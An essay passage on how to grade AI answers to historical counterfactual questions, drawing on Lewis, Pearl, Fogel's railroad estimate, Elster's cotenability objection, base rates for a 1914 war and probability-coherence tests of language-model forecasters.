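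Suppose three situations are equally likely: nobody strikes a dry match, someone strikes a dry match and it lights, or someone strikes a damp match and it doesn't light. Learning that someone struck the match rules out the first situation and leaves a probability of 1/2 that it lit. Lewis's alternative, called imaging, instead moves the first situation's probability to the most similar situation in which someone strikes the match. That is the second, because the match is dry in both, so the probability that it lights is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

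Someone who sees that a match is unlit, and then learns that it was struck, should conclude that it is damp. This is Goodman's rival argument, and it is correct as a response to new information. Mackie's test therefore suits the conditional reading. For the causal reading, a grader has to check that the answer supposes its antecedent instead of treating it as new information. Lewis agreed that supposing is the right exercise, but he thought saying so was unhelpful, because he saw supposing as just deciding which counterfactuals one believes.

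The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses causal models, which state in advance what depends on what. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, illustrate his method with a kitchen where cooking bacon sets off a smoke alarm and the alarm disturbs the neighbours. All three things have happened, and the question is what would have followed if the alarm had stayed silent. Pearl's method treats the alarm as if somebody had disabled it. It cuts the alarm's link to its causes, so the bacon still cooks, keeps background conditions such as air currents as they were, and recalculates only the alarm's effects. In Lucas and Kemp's figures, something other than the alarm disturbs the neighbours 10 per cent of the time, so there is a 10 per cent chance that they would have been disturbed anyway.

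The answer changes on the conditional reading, where someone merely observes a silent alarm on another day. In the example, bacon cooks on 90 per cent of days and sets off the alarm on 90 per cent of those, and nothing else sets it off. If the alarm is silent, the chance that bacon is cooking is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or about 47 per cent.

In the match example, we set "struck" from outside, leave dryness and oxygen unchanged because striking doesn't affect them, and recalculate whether the match lights. This avoids the circle only because someone has already drawn an arrow from striking to lighting, and that arrow is a claim about what striking would do. There is no agreed diagram for July 1914, so the grader has to judge whether the answer's implied diagram is right, for example in treating Vienna's grievance, but not Russia's rearmament, as an effect of the murder.

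Human graders may also need to be told which method to use. Lucas and Kemp ran six experiments and reanalysed four by Lance Rips. They found that people sometimes reasoned backwards from effect to cause, inferring that if the alarm had been silent, there would have been no bacon. A model that allowed for this matched people's judgements better than Pearl's model did.

### Fogel's railroads

The best-known historical dispute about cotenability concerns American railroads. In the economist Walt Rostow's theory of the stages of economic growth, railroads were key to the American economy's "takeoff". The economic historian Robert Fogel tested their importance in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by asking how the economy would have done without them.

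In his 1962 article *Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Fogel accepted that railroads had decisively beaten canals and rivers in the competition for freight. But a better service can win all the customers while adding little to national income, if the next-best service is nearly as good. The value of the railroads therefore depended on what would have replaced them. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?*, Fogel simulated the canals that Americans would have built without railroads.

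National Review reports that 76 per cent of the farmland in use in 1890 lay within forty miles of the waterways Fogel counted. Nearly all the rest was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux*, Fogel put the railroads' contribution in 1890, the year he measured, at no more than 5 per cent of gross national product, the yearly output of a country's residents. That is small when spread over decades of growth. If a hypothetical economy grew by 4 per cent a year for sixty years, ending up 5 per cent smaller would mean growing by about 3.9 per cent a year instead.

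Fogel also suggested that without railroads, inventors would have developed the internal combustion engine much sooner, and cars and trucks could have replaced horse-drawn wagons decades earlier. In *Logic and Society* (1978), the philosopher Jon Elster objected that this claim conflicts with the premise that there were no railroads. In Tetlock and Belkin's summary, which Futures of Science quotes, a theory of innovation that implies cars fifty years early should also imply railroads. Lebow agrees, arguing that the technology needed to make cars would almost certainly have led to railroads as well.

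### What Elster's objection refutes

Elster's objection defeats the argument about early motor vehicles in the form Fogel gave it, but it does not refute the estimate of 5 per cent. That estimate depends on waterways and wagons, although Lebow's summary makes the early engine sound like the reason for Fogel's whole conclusion. The estimate does need its own connecting principle, that investors build whichever known form of transport is profitable. This principle fits the antecedent because canals were an old technology, so it requires no theory of invention, and because the antecedent removes railroads from the investors' options. Tetlock and Belkin also say that Elster did not show Fogel was wrong.

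Richard Evans, the critic of "what if" history, denies that Fogel was writing counterfactual history. He says Fogel took the contribution of railroads out of a statistical model and never suggested that Americans might not have built them. Virmajoki answers that a counterfactual doesn't have to suggest that either, because a historian can simply stipulate a change and work out what follows. On either view, Fogel's estimate doesn't need an explanation for the absence of railroads. The claim about engines does need one, because it is about what inventors would have done, and railroads were among their inventions.

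Stanley Engerman's reply, *Counterfactuals and the New Economic History* (1980), found little disagreement in principle between Elster and many of the economic historians he criticised.

### Does the antecedent have to be likely?

Elster held that a theory must be weak enough to permit the antecedent and strong enough to give a clear conclusion. He also required that it be possible to insert the antecedent "into the real past". Many historians work this way. Reiss describes how Yuen Foong Khong asked what would have happened if Britain had confronted Hitler in 1938. Because Neville Chamberlain was too committed to appeasement to adopt a tougher policy, Khong looked for someone else who might have been prime minister, and found Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill.

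Virmajoki rejects the requirement with an example about bacteria. A culture doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 bacteria instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. The culture could not have reached 8,000 by then if it doubled every hour from 1,000, but the counterfactual is still clear. Virmajoki therefore argues that an antecedent need not be likely, or even possible, under the principles that connect it to the consequent.

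He is right about the bacteria, but Fogel's engine differs in how long the assumption must hold. The bacteria antecedent sets the count once, as if someone had added another 4,000, and doubling then continues, so it conflicts with the principle only at the moment of the change. The absence of railroads has to last for decades, while Fogel's principle of invention is supposed to be at work. A matching question about bacteria would have no consistent answer, because it would keep the culture at 8,000 all day and also use the doubling to predict its size that evening.

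Virmajoki could reply that an imagined intervention can have a lasting effect, as a permanent ban on railroads would. Early motor vehicles would then be plausible again, because inventors who could not sell locomotives might have tried something else. But anyone making this argument has to state that the effect lasts, and whatever prevents railroads must not also prevent engine-building. A shortage of skilled metalworkers would not qualify, since building engines requires them too.

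A grader can therefore accept an unlikely antecedent and check whether the principle, applied from the date of the change, would, during the period when the antecedent must hold, bring back what it removed.

### A procedure for finding conflicts

The following routine combines Elster's rule with that question. It is a construction, with no published trial behind it.

1. List the principles, including unstated ones. Wherever the answer has a "so" or a "because", write down the weakest generalisation that would support the step.
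2. Test each principle against the antecedent by running it forward from the date of the change.
3. Test the principles in pairs. Apply each one to the people or countries for which the answer used the other.
4. Record the first conflict. Copy out the clashing passages and explain the clash in a sentence.

Listing the weakest generalisation an answer needs keeps the grading fair. If the answer needs only "declining powers sometimes attack", it should not lose marks because the grader wrote "always" and then found an exception.

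The number of pairs grows quickly, since n principles make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four principles make 6 pairs and ten make 45, so with a long answer the grader may have to test only the principles that the conclusion depends on. Checking pairs can also miss a contradiction among three or more principles. For example, an answer might assume that the admirals will get a new fleet, that the generals will get a new army, and that the treasury can afford only one of the two. Any two of these assumptions can be true together, but all three cannot.

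Recording only the first conflict saves work, since later steps may depend on the same faulty assumptions. It also gives two graders something definite to compare.

### One hidden conflict

Here is an invented AI answer to the Sarajevo question from the previous section, in which both shots miss and the police arrest Princip:

"Vienna would have settled for a trial and a protest. Austria-Hungary was losing ground to its rivals, and a power in that position avoids risks. But another Balkan crisis would have come by 1916, and Germany would have used it to start a war with Russia. Germany's generals expected the Russian army to overtake theirs by 1917, so they would have fought while they could still win. The probability of a general war by the end of 1916 is 60 per cent."

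The answer reads well, and each country's behaviour seems reasonable. It depends on three principles, of which it states only the one about caution:

- Caution: a power that is losing ground avoids risks.
- Recurrence: Balkan crises would have kept coming without the murder.
- Striking early: a power that expects to fall behind fights while it can still win.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Caution and the antecedent | Fit; Vienna can be cautious after a missed shot |
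| Recurrence and the antecedent | Fit; the Balkan rivalries were older than the plot |
| Striking early and the antecedent | Fit; the generals' fear of Russia did not depend on the murder |
| Caution and recurrence | Fit; a crisis could begin without Vienna, as the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 had |
| Caution and striking early | Conflict; Germany is losing ground to Russia, so caution would keep it out of the war that striking early has it start |

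The grader stops there and records the sentence about avoiding risks next to the one about fighting while Germany could still win. The conflict is easy to miss because the answer applies caution only to Austria-Hungary and striking early only to Germany. A better answer might have said that a declining power avoids risks unless it expects to win, and then argued that Germany expected to win and Austria-Hungary did not. The grader should not supply that argument, because nothing in the answer indicates that the two claims conflict.

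As with Fogel, the grader should then ask whether the conclusion depends on the principle that caused the inconsistency. The prediction of a general war doesn't depend on caution, which the answer uses to explain Vienna's restraint. It does depend on striking early, because nothing else in the answer explains why Germany fought, and without that explanation the 60 per cent estimate has no support.

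## Checking the answer against established laws, base rates and further evidence

Suppose the AI model drops its remark about Vienna's caution. Its remaining assumptions no longer conflict, but its 60 per cent estimate still depends on the principle that a power expecting to fall behind fights while it can still win. That principle may be false. The grader can use Tetlock and Belkin's last three criteria to check, by comparing the principle with accepted theory, comparing the conclusion with how often such things happen, and looking for other cases where the principle should hold.

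### How well established is the principle?

Some connecting principles are beyond dispute. In Futures of Science, Virmajoki gives the example of a car that hits a wall at 100 km/h. The claim that nobody would have been hurt at 40 km/h relies on the same physics as the real crash and changes only the driver's choice of speed.

Few historical arguments have that kind of support. Levy, like Lebow, finds few established laws in international relations, where most generalisations are contested theories or modest tendencies that hold only in some settings. He still wants arguments to use theory, because without it nothing limits the stories a writer can tell about an imagined past. But he allows an answer about a single case to use a generalisation that holds only under conditions like those of the case. He also allows it to use different theories for different steps, if each is well supported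 in its own field and their predictions are reasonably consistent.

A grader therefore needs a scale instead of a pass mark. The one below is a construction:

| Support for the principle | Example | What the answer may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of nature | A slower car hits a wall with less energy | State the result as fact |
| Strong regularity, cause disputed | Democracies rarely fight each other | Say "probably", and mention the dispute if the cause matters |
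| Tendency under some conditions | Powers that expect to fall behind sometimes attack | Use it as one reason, and show that the conditions held |
| Invented for this case | Vienna always waited for a trial | Nothing, until it has support from elsewhere |

The second row is the hardest to grade. Political scientists have called the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, "the closest thing we have to an empirical law" in their field. Some suspect that a hidden factor produces both the democracy and the peace. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021) calculates that such a factor would have to be 47 times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs to explain the link. By the same measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

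A counterfactual needs support from the cause of a pattern as well as the pattern itself. For example, the claim that a democratic Germany would not have fought France in 1914 has good support if democracy itself keeps the peace, perhaps because voters bear the burden of war and can remove leaders who start one. But Swissinfo reports that some researchers credit trade or shared membership of international organisations instead. If they are right, making Germany democratic might have made little difference.

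Even the role of voters is disputed. In survey experiments, researchers describe a country close to building nuclear weapons and ask people whether they would support military action against it. Earlier experiments found more reluctance when the country was a democracy. In 2025, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argued that people who read "democracy" picture a mostly white country, which explains their reluctance. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) uses the dispute to illustrate a general difficulty. If the effect of democracy shrinks once people know the country's racial make-up, that alone doesn't show whether democracy affected answers through assumptions about race or matters more for some countries than for others.

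Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025) reviews this research and concludes that the best statistical work supports democracy as a primary cause of peace between similarly democratic states. A month earlier, Walt (2025) wrote of the theory's "potential fall" in *Democratic Peace Theory, R.I.P*. An answer that cites only the pattern deserves a high mark for theoretical support. The mark should be somewhat lower if the answer depends on democracy being the cause, and lower still if it presents the cause as settled.

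### Choosing a comparison class

Excellent statistics exist for some counterfactuals. Levy points out that American football analysts publish each side's probability of winning at every moment of a game, so we can estimate how a team's chances would have changed if a player had caught a pass he missed. No similar statistics exist for whether President Al Gore would have invaded Iraq. The psychologist Robyn Dawes held that a counterfactual inference is justified only if it rests on reasonable statistical evidence. Levy thinks this is too strict and would also accept evidence like that of Frank Harvey, who studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

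For the Sarajevo question, a grader can at least calculate a base rate, how often the consequent occurs in comparable situations. The result depends heavily on which situations count as comparable. The question is about a war involving Germany, Russia and France that begins within two and a half years of 28 June 1914.

*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) uses a list of 95 major wars between states, each with at least 1,000 deaths. If the list covers the 181 years from 1823 to 2003, an average of about 0.52 wars began each year, or 1.31 every two and a half years. If wars begin independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in that time is e^−1.31, or 27 per cent, and the chance of at least one is 73 per cent.

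That figure doesn't support the model's 60 per cent, because it counts a war between any two countries on Earth. Narrower classes give very different results. Between Waterloo in June 1815 and June 1914, the five traditional great powers of Europe (Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia, later Germany) fought one another in the Crimean War and in the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870. Only the Crimean War involved more than two of them.

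| Comparison class | Count | Chance by the end of 1916 |
|---|---|---|
| Any major war between states | 95 in 181 years | 73% |
| War between European great powers | 4 in 99 years | 10% |
| War among three or more of them | 1 in 99 years | 2.5% |
| Great-power crisis that ends in general war | 0 of 4 crises | 17% |

The last row counts crises instead of years. Europe had four serious crises between 1905 and 1913: two over Morocco, one over Bosnia and one during the Balkan Wars. None led to a general war, but four peaceful outcomes do not show that war was impossible. A standard correction, Laplace's rule, adds one to the number of wars and two to the number of crises, which gives (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or a 17 per cent chance of a general war per crisis. Four crises in about nine years suggest roughly one more by the end of 1916.

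This class suits the answer best, because the answer's argument is that another crisis would have set off the war. The broad class has more cases, but most of them have nothing to do with that argument. Long periods also mix different eras. The analysis of 95 wars searched for a point at which the pattern of battle deaths changed, using the frequency of the word "anti-war" in books to help locate it. If the pattern did change, an average across the whole period describes neither the wars before the change nor those after it well.

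The way governments handled the crisis of July 1914 is also evidence of how ready they were for war. The crisis would not have happened if Princip had missed, but their readiness would have been the same. Counting the crisis as a fifth case raises the estimate to (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 29 per cent. The murder made the crisis unusually severe, so it should probably count for less than a full case, which puts the base rate between 17 and 29 per cent.

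An answer can start from the base rate and depart from it for good reasons, and odds show how strong those reasons must be. A probability of 17 per cent is odds of 1 to 5, and 60 per cent is odds of 3 to 2, which is 7.5 times as high. To move from 17 to 60 per cent, the answer needs evidence that is 7.5 times as likely before a crisis that ends in general war as before one that does not. Starting from 29 per cent, it needs evidence that is 3.75 times as likely. The generals' fear of Russia is unlikely to be enough alone, since they had the same fear in 1912 and no general war followed. An answer justifies its 60 per cent better if it explains what had changed by 1914, such as the speed of Russian rearmament.

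### Looking for the principle in other cases

A generalisation can fit every known case by accident. Virmajoki gives the example that he owns only Adidas shirts. This is true, but a single gift from a Nike shop would make it false, so it can't support any claim about what he would have worn in different circumstances. Tetlock and Belkin's projectability criterion is meant to exclude such generalisations. Levy adds that confidence should grow with the number and variety of successful checks.

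To test the principle about striking early, the grader first writes down that, if it is true, other powers that expected a rival to overtake them and thought they could win now should have attacked. The grader then chooses cases by that expectation, before looking at who attacked. A list of wars would include aggressors who feared decline but omit countries that had the same fear and stayed at peace.

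| Case | Reason to strike early | Attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1905 | Japan had beaten Russia, which would recover | No |
| Japan, 1941 | An American oil embargo and naval building programme | Yes |
| United States, 1945–49 | Sole owner of the atomic bomb, with a Soviet one expected | No |

Three cases chosen for illustration cannot establish a rate, but they are enough to refute a claim of "always". The answer therefore needs to explain why Germany after 1914 would have behaved like Japan in 1941 and unlike Germany in 1905.

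Virmajoki doubts that such checks settle much. A prediction never follows from one principle alone, so when it fails, a defender can blame another assumption. The defender might say, for instance, that the American case doesn't count because democracies rarely start wars of this kind. The grader can accept that defence only if it becomes part of the principle. The revised principle, "Undemocratic powers that expect to fall behind attack while they can win", still covers Germany in 1914, but it also covers Germany in 1905, where its prediction fails.

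An evaluator can also test an explanation against future cases. *Frameworks in Historiography. Explanation, Scenarios, and Futures* argues that anyone who explains a past event is committed to a set of possible futures, and calls this the "put-your-money-where-your-mouth-is" principle. If a model explains the outbreak of war in 1914 by fear of decline, its explanation implies that the same fear should matter for declining powers today. An evaluator can ask the model for forecasts about those powers and later check them against what happens.

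### When rival answers all pass

Levy and Lebow disagree about the Sarajevo question, and none of these checks resolves their disagreement. In Levy's account, Lebow argues that Russia's growing strength would by 1917 have forced Germany to replace the Schlieffen Plan, its plan for a quick offensive, with a more defensive strategy, making a later crisis less likely to lead to war. Levy finds that picture of 1917 plausible, but argues that German leaders would have found it plausible too and gone to war to prevent it. Both assume that the assassin missed and that Russia was growing stronger, and both rely on a recognisable theory of how states behave, but Lebow predicts peace where Levy predicts war.

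Tetlock and Belkin worried about this situation, in which each school has its favourite counterfactuals, and called the prospect "disturbing". Later evidence that believers in general laws tend to reject inconvenient counterfactuals makes the worry more serious. Tetlock and Belkin propose testing the principles themselves. Each school must derive predictions from its theory and compare them with old or new data, and theories that do badly can no longer be used to support counterfactuals. Levy similarly wants to test rival counterfactuals directly against each other. For 1914, he would begin by asking whether the other conditions that pushed Germany towards war that summer would have lasted, or returned, over the next two or three years.

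Virmajoki calls it somewhat naive to expect such tests to decide between schools. Historians' accounts of past cases already depend on theories, and history may change too much between periods for one set of generalisations to cover it. People who need to prepare for the future can't wait for the tests to finish, and new schools will keep appearing. He adds that if graders threw out every theory that lacks adequate support, they would have to give up counterfactuals altogether.

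He proposes mapping the possibilities instead. The historian keeps the antecedent fixed, takes each serious theory in turn and works out what would have followed if it were true. Virmajoki doesn't consider all theories equal, since he thinks people can judge their credibility to some extent. *Frameworks in Historiography* gives an example of how a theory can have difficulty explaining an event by its own standards. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington tested Einstein's theory of gravity by photographing stars during an eclipse, and he set aside the photographs that conflicted with it. A historian who believes that science advances by rejecting refuted theories would expect those photographs to have counted against Einstein's theory, and so has to look for another explanation of its acceptance.

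The two approaches lead to different marks. Suppose Levy's theory gives a 75 per cent chance of general war by the end of 1916 and Lebow's gives 15 per cent (both figures are invented). On Tetlock and Belkin's approach, the answer should weight the theories by how well each has performed in other cases and give one probability. An answer of 60 per cent implies a weight of three-quarters on Levy's theory, since 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 15 = 60, and the grader can ask what justifies that weight. On Virmajoki's approach, an answer that reports 75 per cent under Levy's theory and 15 per cent under Lebow's can earn full marks without combining them, while a bare 60 per cent loses marks because it omits the disagreement.

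Mapping can protect a theory with a terrible record, and an answer of "between 15 and 75 per cent" is hard to compare with others. Testing produces a single number, but when there are few other cases to test against, the mark may depend on the grader's own school. The sensible compromise is to ask for the map in every answer, and also for the weights when there are enough other cases to support them.

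### Four schools of thought on China

Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) tried a kind of mapping with numbers in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*. American experts blame the decline in relations with China on various past decisions, and the researchers wanted to know how much those decisions mattered. They interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more and sorted the opinions into four schools by how aggressive and how capable each thought China was. They described each school in an 800-word essay, then cut the essay to 80 words.

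Next they turned the opinions into probabilities. They estimated, for example, that the most alarmed school was 80 per cent confident that China had become more aggressive, while the least alarmed was 30 per cent confident. They then estimated what probability each school would give to five futures:

- China lashes out militarily within ten years.
- China gains a large technological lead over the United States.
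- China matches American military strength.
- China runs into unexpected economic trouble.
- The two countries cooperate to their mutual benefit.

The authors started with 20 baseline forecasts, one for each combination of four schools and five futures. They then changed the past in four ways that the experts had raised. In one, the United States pressed Taiwan more consistently to strengthen its defences. In the others, it took a harder line over the Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, or never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. For each change, the authors re-estimated how each school would see China's intentions and capabilities. They then revised the forecasts using a Bayesian network, a model of how some probabilities depend on others, which gave 80 new forecasts, 20 for each altered history.

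The probabilities hardly changed. In the largest shift the article quotes, the most alarmed school's probability that China would lash out fell from 39 to 32 per cent when Taiwan's defences were assumed to be better prepared. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by only 3 percentage points. No event went from likely to unlikely, and almost every change was within the original forecast's margin of error.

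The authors estimated all the probabilities themselves, from what the experts had said and written, so this result does not establish that the experts' turning points were unimportant. They call their measure a "silver" standard because it tracks how a changed past would alter analysts' views of the present and cannot show what would really have happened.

The structure of such a model can also produce small shifts. In a simplified version with invented figures, a school is 80 per cent confident that China is aggressive. It gives a 45 per cent chance of an attack if China is aggressive and 15 per cent if it is not, so its forecast is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 15 = 39 per cent. To lower that forecast by just 7 points, to 32 per cent, the school's confidence that China is aggressive would have to fall from 80 to about 57 per cent.

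Scoblic and colleagues discuss several explanations for their result. Perhaps nobody should put numbers on such opinions, or perhaps the researchers misread the experts. One expert had written that it was "time to take seriously the possibility" of China using force against Taiwan, which could mean almost any probability. The researchers may have picked the wrong events, although they reply that experts would hardly argue about these decisions if everyone knew they were unimportant. A more interesting possibility is that the model is right and the experts disagree with what their own beliefs imply, since simple statistical models often outperform expert judgement. The supposed turning points may also have been minor.

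The pilot's results don't show which of these explanations is right. The authors suggest working more closely with the experts, which would at least show whether the estimates match what the experts believe. Another difficulty is that the authors describe their method as updating forecasts on "learning" that history had gone differently, which is the conditional reading of a counterfactual. Someone who learns that Taiwan armed itself heavily might infer that China had looked more threatening all along, and that inference would hide some of the calming effect of the weapons. A grader who borrows the method should ask for the causal reading.

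### A rule for graders

The most useful part of the pilot for a grader is its layout, which links each forecast to a named school and shows how the forecasts differ. A single answer should likewise earn credit for naming the theory its conclusion depends on, and further credit for saying what would change under a serious rival theory.

For Sarajevo, an answer would earn both if it said: "This estimate assumes that states facing decline go to war while they can still win. On that view, the chance of a general war by the end of 1916 is about 75 per cent. If Russia's growth would instead have pushed Germany into a defensive strategy, the chance is nearer 15 per cent. I favour the first view only weakly, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. My overall estimate is therefore 50 per cent."

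An answer that only adds "historians disagree" earns neither credit, because it doesn't say what they disagree about or how that affects the estimate. The grader should also refuse credit for a rival theory that nobody holds. Naming a theory doesn't make it true, so the grader should still mark the principle separately on how well other evidence supports it.

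## Scoring stated probabilities by whether they agree with each other

The Sarajevo answer that named its rival theory put the chance of a general war at 75 per cent under one theory, 15 per cent under the other and 50 per cent overall. If those are the only two theories, an overall figure of 80 per cent would have been inconsistent with the other two figures, because no weighted average of 75 and 15 can exceed 75.

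Those three numbers would be incoherent, because no single set of probabilities is consistent with all of them, so at least one would have to be wrong. Incoherent numbers are also hard to act on. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is unclear how to reconcile estimates that directly conflict.

Four rules cover most cases. P(A) stands for the probability of A.

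| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| Conditioning | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) |

The rules apply only to probabilities that share an antecedent. They don't relate the chance of war if Princip misses to the chance of war if nobody attacks the archduke, because those are two different imagined histories. A model must also give the same probability to two wordings of the same event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats this as a precondition for coherence, since a model whose probabilities change with the wording is assigning them to sentences instead of events.

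### A bet that cannot lose

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to Austria-Hungary going to war with Serbia by the end of 1916 if Princip had missed, 0.25 to it going to war with Italy, and 0.70 to it going to war with at least one of them. The last probability is too high, because the disjunction rule limits it to 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

Someone could bet against the model by using its stated probabilities as prices for tickets that pay 1 if the event happens. The bettor buys a ticket on A for 0.30 and one on B for 0.25, then sells the model a ticket on "A or B" for 0.70, which puts the bettor 0.15 ahead before any ticket pays out.

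| What happens | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Profit, with the initial 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither war | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| War with Serbia only | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| War with Italy only | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Both wars | 2 | 1 | 1.15 |

Nobody could settle these bets, because nobody can observe that version of 1916. The argument still holds, because the model loses in every row.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Isaiah Andrews proposes using this theorem to evaluate AI models without an answer key.

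*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the theorem to measure inconsistency as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. In the example, the bettor stakes one unit on each of three events and is guaranteed 0.15, which is 0.05 per unit. The smallest change that makes the numbers consistent also moves each of them by 0.05, to 0.35 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.65 for "A or B". At least one of the original numbers must therefore miss the true probability by 0.05 or more.

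### A chain of five steps

Lebow's warning about long chains follows from the conditioning rule. Take an answer that reaches general war in five steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it:

| Step | Probability that the chain gets this far |
|---|---|
| Another Balkan crisis breaks out | 0.80 |
| Austria-Hungary attacks Serbia | 0.64 |
| Russia mobilises | 0.51 |
| Germany declares war on Russia | 0.41 |
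| France joins Russia | 0.33 |

If the answer then puts general war at 0.8, it gives the whole chain the probability of a single step. The probability could not exceed 0.33 if all five steps were necessary, so a figure of 0.8 requires other routes to the same war, perhaps through a quarrel over Morocco. If q is the chance of general war when the chain breaks, then 0.33 + 0.67 × q = 0.8, so q is about 0.70. The answer would need to include reasons for a 70 per cent chance of war by those other routes, far above the base rate of 17 to 29 per cent calculated earlier.

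A grader can look for this gap by asking for the overall probability in one session and for the parts in others. Potash (2026) ran a similar test on seven recent models in *Latent Coherence*. Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and then answered separate queries about the probability of an outcome, the probability of each hidden cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. Combining the last two sets should reproduce the first probability.

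For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and combined figures differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Some models had much larger gaps on claims with several linked parts and only verbal evidence. On those claims, the average gap was equivalent to the difference between 50 and 65 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and between 50 and 69 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The gaps also helped to identify bad answers. Where a model's two figures differed widely, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as where they nearly agreed. This is partly arithmetic, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a wide gap doesn't show which figure is worse. Gemini's direct answers were usually worse than its combined figures, while for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the combined figure was worse. A grader who finds a direct answer of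 0.8 and a chain that gives 0.33 should therefore record the conflict without assuming that 0.33 is right.

Some gaps come from unstable answers rather than conflicting judgements. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate the two. GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Many of Gemini's gaps persisted across all three wordings.

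### Do coherent models forecast better?

Coherence would be more useful to a grader if it also indicated accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All of these questions resolved between May and August 2024. The researchers built groups of logically related questions from them and put each question separately to eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

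They measured violations in two ways. The arbitrage measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market whose prices are the model's probabilities. For the frequentist measure, they imagined a forecaster who runs many simulations and reports how often each event occurs, then calculated how many standard deviations the model's probabilities lie from anything such a forecaster would report.

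Both measures grow smoothly, so a model that says 48 per cent on one run and 50 on the next gets almost no penalty. The arbitrage measure is stricter near 0 and 1. If a model gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the violation is about 0.01, which the team used as its threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that is also 0.10 away from 1, but the same formula gives a violation of about 0.057.

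The table lists the ten checks. The middle columns show the correlation between models' violations on the arbitrage measure and their Brier scores. High values are bad on both, so a correlation near 1 means the more coherent models were also more accurate.

| Check | Market questions | News questions | Result of always answering 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Pass |
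| Two wordings get the same number | 0.57 | 0.13 | Pass |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 | Pass |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Pass |
| "A and B" is within its limits | 0.68 | 0.54 | Pass |
| "A or B" is within its limits | 0.14 | −0.24 | Pass |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fail |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fail |
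| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fail |
| A equals its average over B and not-B | 0.20 | −0.11 | Pass |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditioning checks did best, which is encouraging for grading chains of causes. Negation, the easiest check to run, had a correlation with the wrong sign on the news questions. The combined correlations were higher on the frequentist measure, at 0.85 and 0.66.

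Some of this correlation exists only because better models are better at both tasks. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. There were also few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than always answering 0.5.

In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about a stock's return on the next trading day, using 14 logically related events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The models differed far more in coherence than in Brier score. Guaranteed profits ranged from about 0.002 to 0.2 per unit staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

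They also applied the measure to GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts for single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, whose outcomes nobody yet knows. The model's guaranteed loss was between 0.007 and 0.008, over three times its loss on next-day forecasts. This shows that the measure can be computed without outcomes, but not that it tracks accuracy that far ahead. Neither study has tested the link on counterfactuals, for which Brier scores can't be computed.

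A correlation between coherence and accuracy across models doesn't mean that making one model more coherent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular coherence checks. The forecasts improved on those checks, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. Moving its forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. They then trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind each group of related forecasts and revise the forecasts together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and cut violations by 82 to 90 per cent. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 per cent. A grader who finds a conflict should therefore check which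 number the reasoning supports, and should not credit a model just for making its numbers consistent, since that alone did little for accuracy.

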